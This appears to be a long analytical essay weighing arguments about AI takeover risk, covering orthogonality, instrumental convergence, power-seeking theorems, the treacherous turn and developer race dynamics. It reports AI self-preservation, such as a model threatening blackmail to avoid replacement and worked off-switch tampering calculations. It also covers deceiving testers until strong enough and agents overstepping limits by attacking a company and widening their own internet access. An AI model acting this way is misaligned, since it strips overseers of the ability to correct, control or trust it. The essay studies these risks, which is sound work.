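Boudry concedes part of this in his Human Progress essay, agreeing that language models learn from records of humans lying and manipulating. He thinks the models are role-playing when they do the same. In his view, when Claude threatened in one simulation to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it was continuing a story whose details all pointed towards blackmail, and in a romance it would have written love letters instead. He still calls current agents unpredictable and advises against giving them unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

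Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in humans and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, also suspects that models imitate rogue machines from science fiction, a possibility that researchers have begun to test. But she asked Stone what difference the imitation would make to the people affected. The victim of a forged bank transfer loses the same amount whether the forger meant it or was playing a role.

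In a reply to readers of the Human Progress newsletter, Boudry argued that a system without stable goals could wreak havoc, but that taking over the world against human resistance would require long-term planning and goals that stayed the same across situations. He accepts that people could build such a system but doubts that greater intelligence alone would produce one. The distinction is reasonable, though AI companies have commercial reasons to build systems with stable goals, since a customer who hires an agent for a month's work wants it to keep the same aim throughout.

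### Limits built into the design

LeCun still holds the view he defended in 2019. Formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, he founded and now chairs AMI Labs. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the danger did not worry him. He still predicts, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that machines will one day match humans in every domain, including science. He expects people to direct them as a professor directs doctoral students, some of whom are cleverer than the professor, and says "we will still be their boss". He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since doctoral students are supposed to become independent.

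LeCun's confidence rests partly on a different kind of AI. Today's chatbots write one piece of a word at a time, and developers shape their behaviour through examples and ratings. LeCun objects that no training can cover every possible request, so an unusual one may produce nonsense. *Yann LeCun physical AI revolution*, Stellar Moments' summary of one of his talks, says he concluded that nobody can ever guarantee how a language model will behave.

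LeCun proposes "objective-driven" systems instead. Such a system has a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A person specifies a goal, and the system searches for a series of actions that should achieve it. Guardrails rule out unacceptable plans during this search. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee would discard any plan in which it expected to knock someone over, even if it had never encountered that situation in training. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the remaining risk to that of aeroplanes.

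Such a guardrail can only be as good as the predictions it checks. LeCun says that detailed predictions get harder further into the future, so the robot might reliably avoid collisions but fail to predict a harm that takes years to develop, such as people becoming unable to manage without it. Someone must also define harm in terms the world model can represent.

LeCun gives other reasons not to worry about the language models already in use. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly, according to the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026). He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that training never covers every request. The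 limits of current AI will also no longer be reassuring if machines become as capable as he expects.

*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames recent incidents involving rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain AI systems during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and according to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun said that the agents did what they had been designed to do. If he is right, the attack is not evidence of a wish for power, and machines can attack a company without one.

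### Power as a means

The case against an inborn desire for power is strong. Nobody has found a reason why intelligence alone should produce one, and the elephants are evidence that it need not. By the same reasoning, intelligence does not bring kindness either, so a machine's behaviour will depend on the goals it ends up with. Some people may deliberately give a machine harmful goals. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) considers this the strongest argument against dismissing the danger, because dismissing it means predicting that no one able to build a malevolent AI will choose to.

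Bostrom and others argue that a machine might also seek power because power would help it complete some harmless task. Boudry's answer is to make every goal conditional, so that the system pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions. He notes that a chess program tries to win but does not resist when someone unplugs it one move from checkmate.

In the newsletter discussion, Boudry offered another example, an intelligent drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up. Such a drone has no instinct for self-preservation. One reader replied that it must still keep itself intact until it reaches the target. Boudry responded that it would not care about being switched off if its operators overruled the original order. That is true if the drone's goal includes obeying the new order, but if its only goal is to destroy the target, the new order is an obstacle to that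 goal.

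## The view that a takeover needs neither consciousness nor hatred

A drone can treat a new order as an obstacle without fearing death or disliking its operators. Many researchers who take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously worry about machines like this. They argue that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that many different goals require the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could therefore come into conflict with people even if it felt no hostility toward them.

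### Intelligence leaves the goal open

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like positions along the perpendicular axes of a graph. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which would be as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing diseases. Zador and LeCun rely on much the same separation of intelligence from goals when they argue that intelligence brings no wish to dominate.

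Bostrom argues that a machine could plan brilliantly without seeing that counting sand is pointless or that harming people is wrong. A common objection is that a truly intelligent machine would realize both. Bostrom allows that there may be moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, but a machine could lack whatever ability that understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

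Bostrom recognizes some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, his colleague Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

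The thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely it is, so it doesn't imply that developers who train a machine to be helpful will end up with one that counts grains of sand. Bostrom did expect simple goals to be technically easier to build into a machine than human values. Language models have since made part of the work of building in human values easier, because they learn a great deal about those values from human writing. But a model that can describe human values may not act on them.

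### The same means for many goals

One might predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this using the example of a chess-playing robot (Omohundro, 2008, *The basic AI drives*). The robot's goal is harmless, but it can't play chess when it is switched off, so if it plans well, it will try to prevent that. More computers would help it play better, and because its goal concerns only chess, it has no reason to care who was using them before. In a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro compared such a robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, transcript).

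The robot would also protect the goal itself. Omohundro imagines somebody persuading a book-loving machine to burn books. By the machine's present values this would be a disaster, since its future self would work against them. He later complained that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the off-switch argument to friends, while members of his audiences had stood up and screamed at him (Omohundro, 2016, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*).

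Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have a reason to file their tax returns, whatever they want from life, but nobody would call that a drive. Bostrom's own term is instrumental convergence, and he lists five instrumental goals: survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

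He qualifies several of them. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, provided that something with the same goal carries on. An agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner. The benefits of more intelligence also do not always outweigh the drawbacks. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

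Russell illustrates the argument with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it's dead. He blames the usual way of building AI, in which people give the machine a fixed objective and it treats that objective as certainly correct.

### The off switch in numbers

Suppose a machine has 100 tasks and scores 1 point for each one it completes. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off after 50 tasks. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. Disabling the switch takes as long as two tasks, so a machine that does this scores 98, which is 8 points better, even though nobody gave it any interest in survival.

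Now suppose that the operators might catch it, in which case it scores nothing.

| What the machine does | Chance that operators catch it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | n/a | 90 |
| Disables the switch | 0% | 98 |
| Disables the switch | 5% | 93.1 |
| Disables the switch | 10% | 88.2 |
| Disables the switch | 30% | 68.6 |

The machine does better by leaving the switch alone when 98 × (1 − p) is less than 90, where p is the chance that the operators catch it disabling the switch. This happens when p is greater than 8/98, or about 8%.

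Whether preventing a shutdown is worthwhile also depends on the length of the job. With 10 tasks instead of 100, the machine would lose only one task on average to a shutdown, fewer than the two it would give up to prevent it. Prevention would also not be worthwhile in the 100-task job if the chance of a shutdown were below 4%. A chess program that doesn't resist being unplugged is therefore weak evidence of how a machine with months of work ahead of it would behave.

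The example assumes that the machine values only its future score, not obedience, honesty or the operators' wishes. If the machine's own scoring deducted 10 points for tampering, disabling the switch would earn at most 88 points, and the machine would leave it alone.

Another remedy is to credit the machine with the 50 points it loses when its operators switch it off. It then scores 100 either way, and tampering would only lower its score by 2. But the credit has to be exactly right. If it were 60 points, the machine could score 110 by provoking its operators into switching it off. Even with the right credit, it has no reason to report that the switch is broken.

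Russell and three colleagues analysed a different remedy in 2017, which is to make the machine unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it has a plan with a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to the owner and a 30% chance of leaving the owner 20 points worse off. Carrying out the plan regardless is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can switch the machine off when it is bad, the average rises to 7. The machine therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, because the owner's use of it supplies information the machine lacks.

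This reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain or the owner less reliable. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, the average would fall to 0.5, and the machine would do better to ignore the switch. A superintelligence might well consider human judgment little better than a coin toss on difficult questions, and it could be confident but wrong about what people want.

### Conflict without hatred

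Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a superintelligence built with current methods could end up with any of an enormous variety of goals, which researchers could neither predict nor shape well. In the book's online supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, they attribute the danger to indifference rather than malice. They imagine a machine that pursues thousands of strange goals, none of which it can best achieve by keeping people happy, alive and free.

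Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would be a problem for such a machine even if they never tried to switch it off, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. The second might claim a share of the universe's resources or destroy the first. The machine would therefore have a deadline it did not control. It would prefer quick plans, which leave less time for something to go wrong, and plans that depend on few decisions by others. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, but they do not expect a race between developers to produce one that does.

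The argument is persuasive for a machine with open-ended goals, no concern for people and little to fear from them, but all three conditions matter. In the table above, a 10% chance of failure was enough to deter the machine, and whether a superintelligence could reduce its risk below that level depends on how much power it could gain. The lack of concern for people also has to be nearly complete. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which often seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of foreigners.

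A 2015 model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests why modest weight might not be enough to protect people. The philosopher David Thorstad describes it in a critique of such models (Thorstad, 2024, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*). The model's universe is made up of regions of bits, each of which is 1, 0 or ruined. The machine can ruin a 1 to gain a unit of energy, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere. It gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted number of 1s. Suppose the region where people live has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 3. Ruining a 1 in the people's region lowers the machine's total by 1, but the energy gained can raise the total by 3 in the other region, so the machine strips the people's region bare despite giving it some weight.

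Thorstad is unimpressed, saying everybody already knew that an agent treats badly whatever it does not care about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans. He adds that the designers choose the weights and would presumably give the human region a large one, so the machine would bring resources into it from elsewhere.

Thorstad is right that nothing in the model makes the human region's weight low. But if the weight were high, the machine would fill the region with 1s whether or not the people there wanted them. So designers have to choose both the right weight and the right thing to maximize. An AI model that learns to flatter the people who rate it already has a slightly wrong goal.

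### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to test whether the argument depends on imagining machines as people. They used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice over time with a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

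They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state, and V* is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from there on. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step.

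If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay for good, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. More options give the agent more draws, so there is a better chance that one of them is high.

The main proof depends on symmetry, which a small case can illustrate. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and settle in state A or state B. The rewards 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and A or B has it in the other four, so staying on is optimal twice as often as switching off. Any three different numbers would give the same result. With 1,000 possible outcomes, only one of which was being off, switching off would be optimal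 in 1 arrangement in 1,000.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this claim for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts enters a single "game over" state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, the optimal player therefore avoids the ghosts, although most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring. The result comes from the layout of the environment and doesn't assume a survival instinct, which rebuts the objection that the whole idea projects human psychology onto machines.

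The paper's conclusion states that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They apply to optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings. They also assume that the agent can observe the complete state of its world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's later and longer treatment, includes a theorem that extends part of the result to policies that are close to optimal.

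The action that brings more power may also not be the one that brings the most reward. In one of the paper's examples, an action that leads to greater power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues did not work out when a machine's gain in power would leave people with less, and a machine could keep its own options open without closing off anyone else's.

Here, "most" gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, as if developers picked one at random. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to specify a good reward function, but the researchers suspect that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

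### Random goals and real ones

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts with random goals but reaches a much less alarming conclusion. He distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he does not try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to collect your atoms, because that would delay the milk.

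Bostrom argued that even a modest goal could lead to unlimited demands for resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips might keep checking that it had made 32, acquiring more resources for every check. His example assumes that the extra checks use up nothing the machine values, whereas the milk errand uses up time, which the machine does value. A limited goal can be safer if the machine also values what it would use up, but its designers have to include this in the goal.

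Gallow then imagines drawing a superintelligence's desires at random, with no bias towards any outcome. In a single choice between two acts, those desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if one act is seizing power. But he finds three biases in more complicated choices. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, though he sees no reason why gaining resources or technology should generally do that.

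Another bias is towards keeping more choices open. Suppose that a machine can take one prize today or choose among nine others tomorrow. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it will take today's prize only one time in ten.

The remaining bias is towards a machine keeping its present desires. Suppose it is about to choose between A and B, but could first adopt new desires that would make it choose A. There are three possible outcomes: it changes its desires and chooses A, keeps them and chooses A, or keeps them and chooses B. If each is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it keeps its desires two times in three.

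Gallow denies that these biases amount to a wish to survive. In one of his examples, a machine can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Roulette leads to more choices, so a machine with random desires will usually play. He adds that one choice may be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

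Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that random goals favour keeping options open. Whether this favours survival depends on what ends the choices. In Gallow's game the safe option ends them, but Turner's model is closer to most real jobs, where shutdown does.

Neither approach indicates what real developers will build. Thorstad objects that theorems with so few assumptions about designers show at most that designers should use some judgment. Designers will presumably avoid goals that obviously call for seizing things. But companies will pay for machines that pursue open-ended goals, such as higher profits or a larger market share. Resources help with those goals far more often than with a randomly chosen goal about the state of the world, so Gallow's odds are probably too low for such machines.

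Thorstad's main objection is that the theorems offer little support for the claim that machines would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Many people pursue some power, few pursue a lot of it at others' expense, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He also finds it odd to imagine machines that are clever enough to defeat humanity but have minds too simple to consider moral reasons.

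Defenders of the argument can reply that Thorstad's scruples came from evolution and upbringing, and that under the orthogonality thesis a very clever machine could have none. But under the same thesis it could also have many, and the theorems do not show how often training would produce a machine without them. Thorstad suggests making a machine weight each plan by the probability that people would judge it morally acceptable. This might rule out the worst plans, if the machine estimated that probability accurately and did not learn to favour plans that people would misjudge.

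### Whether trained systems have fixed goals

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine has a goal. The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) notes that Bostrom seems to suppose designers could give a superintelligence stable and overwhelming final goals. But developers of language models don't write a goal into the program. Gallow wonders why a machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything.

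Thorstad distinguishes what training rewards from what the trained system aims at, if it aims at anything. A model that developers reward for keeping users on a website might learn to seek attention for its own sake. It might instead learn many small habits that kept people reading during training but do not add up to a goal. The off-switch calculation applies to the first model, but it would apply to the second only if those habits happened to make the model act as if it were protecting its score.

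Omohundro argues that capable machines will eventually acquire consistent goals. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy on every trip. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so a machine able to rewrite itself would remove them until it behaved as if it were maximizing a single score. Bostrom doubts that a machine would remove every inconsistency, because removing them takes effort and an agent that expects no one to exploit them loses little by keeping them.

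The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that a rational agent need not protect its goals. In their view, rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal doesn't violate this requirement because it no longer has that goal. For example, a person who gives up wanting to be a doctor isn't irrational for skipping medical school.

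A critic quoted in a discussion of the paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that developers will probably build self-preserving systems anyway. Such a system judges the whole future by its present values, so a future in which its values have changed will usually score badly, whatever rationality requires. The critic thinks people are roughly like this, current AI systems are a little like this, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. If so, the question is what developers will build, which a definition of rationality can't settle.

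The off-switch example also requires only a goal that lasts for 100 tasks, not a permanent one. A system can acquire such a goal when a customer assigns it a long job, even if it had none before and has none afterwards. This goal could lead the system to tamper with a switch, but it would not support a plan to conquer the world over several decades. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, said that the agents had worked to improve their internet access partly because it might be useful in general.

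### Good behaviour while weak

*The Superintelligent Will* ends with a machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It might treat people well as long as cooperation helped it calculate more decimals. If it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity, Bostrom wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". He called this the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

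In the off-switch table, for example, the machine leaves the switch alone when there is a 30% chance that the operators will catch it. If it becomes skilful enough to reduce that chance to 5%, it disables the switch, though its goal has not changed. Until it does so, it behaves well, exactly as a loyal machine would, so the operators can't tell from its record which kind they have.

Suppose a machine's operators initially think it is equally likely to be loyal or waiting for an opportunity. If both kinds of machine pass every test, the odds are still 50:50 after a thousand passes. If a waiting machine would fail 1% of tests, the chance that the machine is waiting falls to about 27% after 100 passes and about 5% after 300. Testing is therefore useful as long as a waiting machine makes mistakes. But a more capable machine will probably make fewer, especially if it can recognize a test, so operators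 can't assume that results from a weaker version will hold for a stronger one.

A treacherous turn is hard to carry out, because the machine has to understand its situation, keep the same goal while people retrain and update it, and judge correctly when it has become strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest that the threat of a rival superintelligence might push a machine into acting too early. A failed attempt would give people a warning while they could still switch the machine off.

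## The view that human self-preservation will prompt precautions

Many people expect that humans would heed a warning of this kind because they want to stay alive. According to this precaution argument, developers will test a machine before they trust it with anything important, since their own lives could be at risk. Customers will stop using a tool that endangers them, and governments will step in when lives are at stake. Proponents accept that a machine might be dangerous, but they expect people to find the danger and deal with it, as they did with steamboats and aircraft.

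### Why people expect precautions

Pinker gave the argument its best-known form in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, from which he adapted the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. He considers stories in which a machine follows an order too literally, such as flooding a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He thinks these stories refute themselves because they require people who are clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". They also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its owners meant. He advises against building a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off.

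In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker supports this view with the history of accidents. At the start of the 20th century, Western societies tolerated very high rates of death and injury in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to write regulations and redesign products. Death rates from such accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peak. Pinker complains that people who predict disaster write as if engineers will suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

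Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of highly capable AI at Google DeepMind, expects developers to fix problems as they appear. In August 2019, while still a doctoral student, he told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that there was a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from specialists in long-term risks. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would learn from the small failures. He also thought developers had a personal reason to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

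Shah was still fairly optimistic when he spoke to the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours in December 2025. He had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He expected developers to train models on tasks lasting at most a week or a month. He thought a model that learned to cheat would therefore probably seek rewards within that period, which is too short for a plan to take over the world. The good behaviour of current models gave him little comfort, because he worried about future systems whose reasoning people would struggle to follow.

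The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to think there will be time for precautions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that after an AI method is invented, it takes a long time to turn it into products and to get people to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work before they gained much from it.

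Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had previously listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, most of which relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They expect organizations to give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

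These arguments rest on four premises:

1. People notice the danger in time.
2. The people who notice it are able to act.
3. Acting is in their own interest.
4. The precautions work.

If any of these is false, people could want very much to survive and still fail to protect themselves.

### Noticing the danger

Testing does not always reveal a fault. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly relying on a physician having spotted the sepsis first. Epic had tested the tool, so the failure did not come from the kind of foolishness that Pinker finds implausible. But people discovered the fault once hospitals used the tool, which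 fits Shah's expectation that failures will come to light while they are still survivable.

The number of such failures matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each small failure gives researchers a 20% chance of finding the underlying fault. They would then have an 89% chance of finding it within ten failures, but only a 20% chance if AI leapt ahead after one. This assumes that each failure offers a fresh chance; if researchers misread every failure in the same way, ten would help no more than one. Shah's optimism depends heavily on gradual progress because it would give researchers more failures to learn from. He told AI Impacts that if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more, though he had little confidence in that figure.

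Developers might also fix the symptom and leave the cause. Shah doubts this, and points to the large amount of research that followed the discovery that some AI systems treat people unfairly. Companies kept using AI in the meantime, which he thinks was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. That is sensible when society can tolerate the harm while it looks for a solution. It is riskier when the fault is hidden, because a patch that makes a system look better encourages people to give it more responsibility.

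A machine that conceals its aims would be even harder to catch. Shah thinks that if a misaligned AI caused extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people, and he would be surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people in a less harmful case. But in the later interview he accepted that a treacherous turn was conceivable and that safety methods would have to withstand one.

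Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system, and advances in AI make deception easier but also help developers detect it. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 was given about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements all but ruled out an impact. The comparison is imperfect because a misaligned machine might behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas observing an asteroid does not change its course.

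### Being able to act

People who notice a danger may be unable to do much about it quickly, even if they work at the company that built the machine. Shah says that a model such as Google's Gemini must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed and fluency in many languages. A change intended to improve safety can unexpectedly make something else worse, so even a company that cares about safety can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they cannot solve every problem.

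Governments may adapt more slowly than safety researchers. Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for 80,000 Hours, reports that Shah expects safety research largely to keep pace if AI begins to automate research, but does not expect governance to do so. Governing requires different skills from AI research, and the people who do it may not want to hand the work to AI.

Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer works only if everyone who could build one follows it. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of refusing, there would be about a 36% chance that all of them would refuse. In practice, the developers would influence one another's decisions. They might all refuse because of a law or a shared scare, or all go ahead because they were in a race.

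Slow adoption gives people more time only if the danger comes from adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to arise mainly when organizations use AI, and much less while companies are developing it. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, which cautious customers could not have delayed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that superintelligent AI may change the world far more than earlier technologies did, and that better governance and technical progress on alignment are both urgent. If so, the slow adoption of earlier technologies in factories and hospitals is a poor guide to how much time people will have.

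### Two developers who both want to live

A precaution may not be worth taking even for someone who would die in the catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose two developers can each pause for safety work or carry on. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither pauses, 8% if one does and 5% if both do. Each developer values avoiding catastrophe at 500, so a 10% risk is an expected loss of 50. A developer that pauses loses 20 by doing so.

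| Who pauses | Risk of catastrophe | Expected loss to A | Expected loss to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | 8% | 60 | 40 |
| Only B | 8% | 40 | 60 |
| Both | 5% | 45 | 45 |

A developer that pauses alone lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, which is worth 10 to it. If its rival has already paused, joining lowers the risk by another 3 percentage points, which is worth 15. Either way the developer gives up 20 by pausing, so neither pauses. Yet a joint pause would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, which is worth 25 to each developer, or 5 more than each gives up. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each pause protects both developers but only the one that pauses bears the loss. The rest of humanity would share the risk too, but neither developer includes them in its calculation.

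The 500 already includes the wish to survive, but a stronger wish would change the result. If each developer valued avoiding catastrophe at more than 1,000, each would pause whatever the other did. Between about 667 and 1,000, each would pause only if it expected the other to. Below 400, even a joint pause would leave both worse off than no pause. Doubling all the risks in the table would have the same effect as doubling the 500, so the result also depends heavily on how dangerous the developers believe their work is.

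AI developers may not be good judges of the danger. Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers' careers, reputations and stock options depend on continued development, and he recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. People also tend to think misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others. A pause can also do harm beyond lost profit. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, observed that people already die because of delays in putting useful AI into practice, including in healthcare. Someone waiting for a cure might want faster development for the sake of their own survival.

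Shah doubts that competition would lead developers to ignore safety. He argues that even if the United States and China each believed that the first to build human-level AI would "win the universe", extinction would still be worse than losing, so both would take far fewer risks. He also expects power to shift gradually between competitors, with no point at which one of them has won. If he is right, a developer would lose little by falling slightly behind. In the example, both developers would pause if each lost less than 10 by doing so.

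Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the opposite case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), where the first team to build a powerful AI wins outright. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team scores 1 for winning without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

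Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The rival therefore gains by overtaking if s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader can choose no more safety than that without giving the rival a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50%, and at 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

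Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams and greater enmity can increase the danger. Better information can too, because a team that knows it is just behind also knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. Their model weakens Shah's argument that extinction is worse than losing. Even if each team thinks a rival's victory is only half as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2. But the model assumes that the race has a finishing line, which Shah doubts, and that no law or agreement restrains the teams.

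### Changing the incentives

Narayanan and Kapoor note that competition has often led firms to neglect safety, for example in the American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries. Such races happen because other people bear the cost of accidents, and they end when regulation makes the firms bear it. In the two-developer example, a penalty of more than 10 for carrying on would make pausing the better choice whatever the other developer did. Both would then pause, so neither would pay the penalty.

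Legal liability could have the same effect, but only through smaller accidents, because nobody could sue after human extinction. If continuing development raised the chance of a smaller accident by 10 percentage points, and a court would award damages of 150, the expected cost would be 15, enough to make each developer pause. Liability would help prevent extinction only if the safety work that made smaller accidents less likely also made extinction less likely.

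Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a case where caution helped a company succeed. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, has done better than more aggressive competitors. Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. A few companies are not much evidence, though, and car crashes were easy to see and to trace to the company responsible.

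Yampolskiy is sceptical of regulation because laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have worked badly. That comparison is weaker as long as only a few large companies can build the most capable systems, because regulators know where to find them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, warns that technologies that spread quickly or have to operate in competitive conditions can disrupt rules that used to work.

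An agreement between the developers to pause would need enforcement, because either could still gain 5 by secretly carrying on. A penalty of 20 would deter this only if the chance of detection were above 25%. Shah thinks a company can simply abandon a published commitment, and prefers outside evaluators who can see what happens inside the company.

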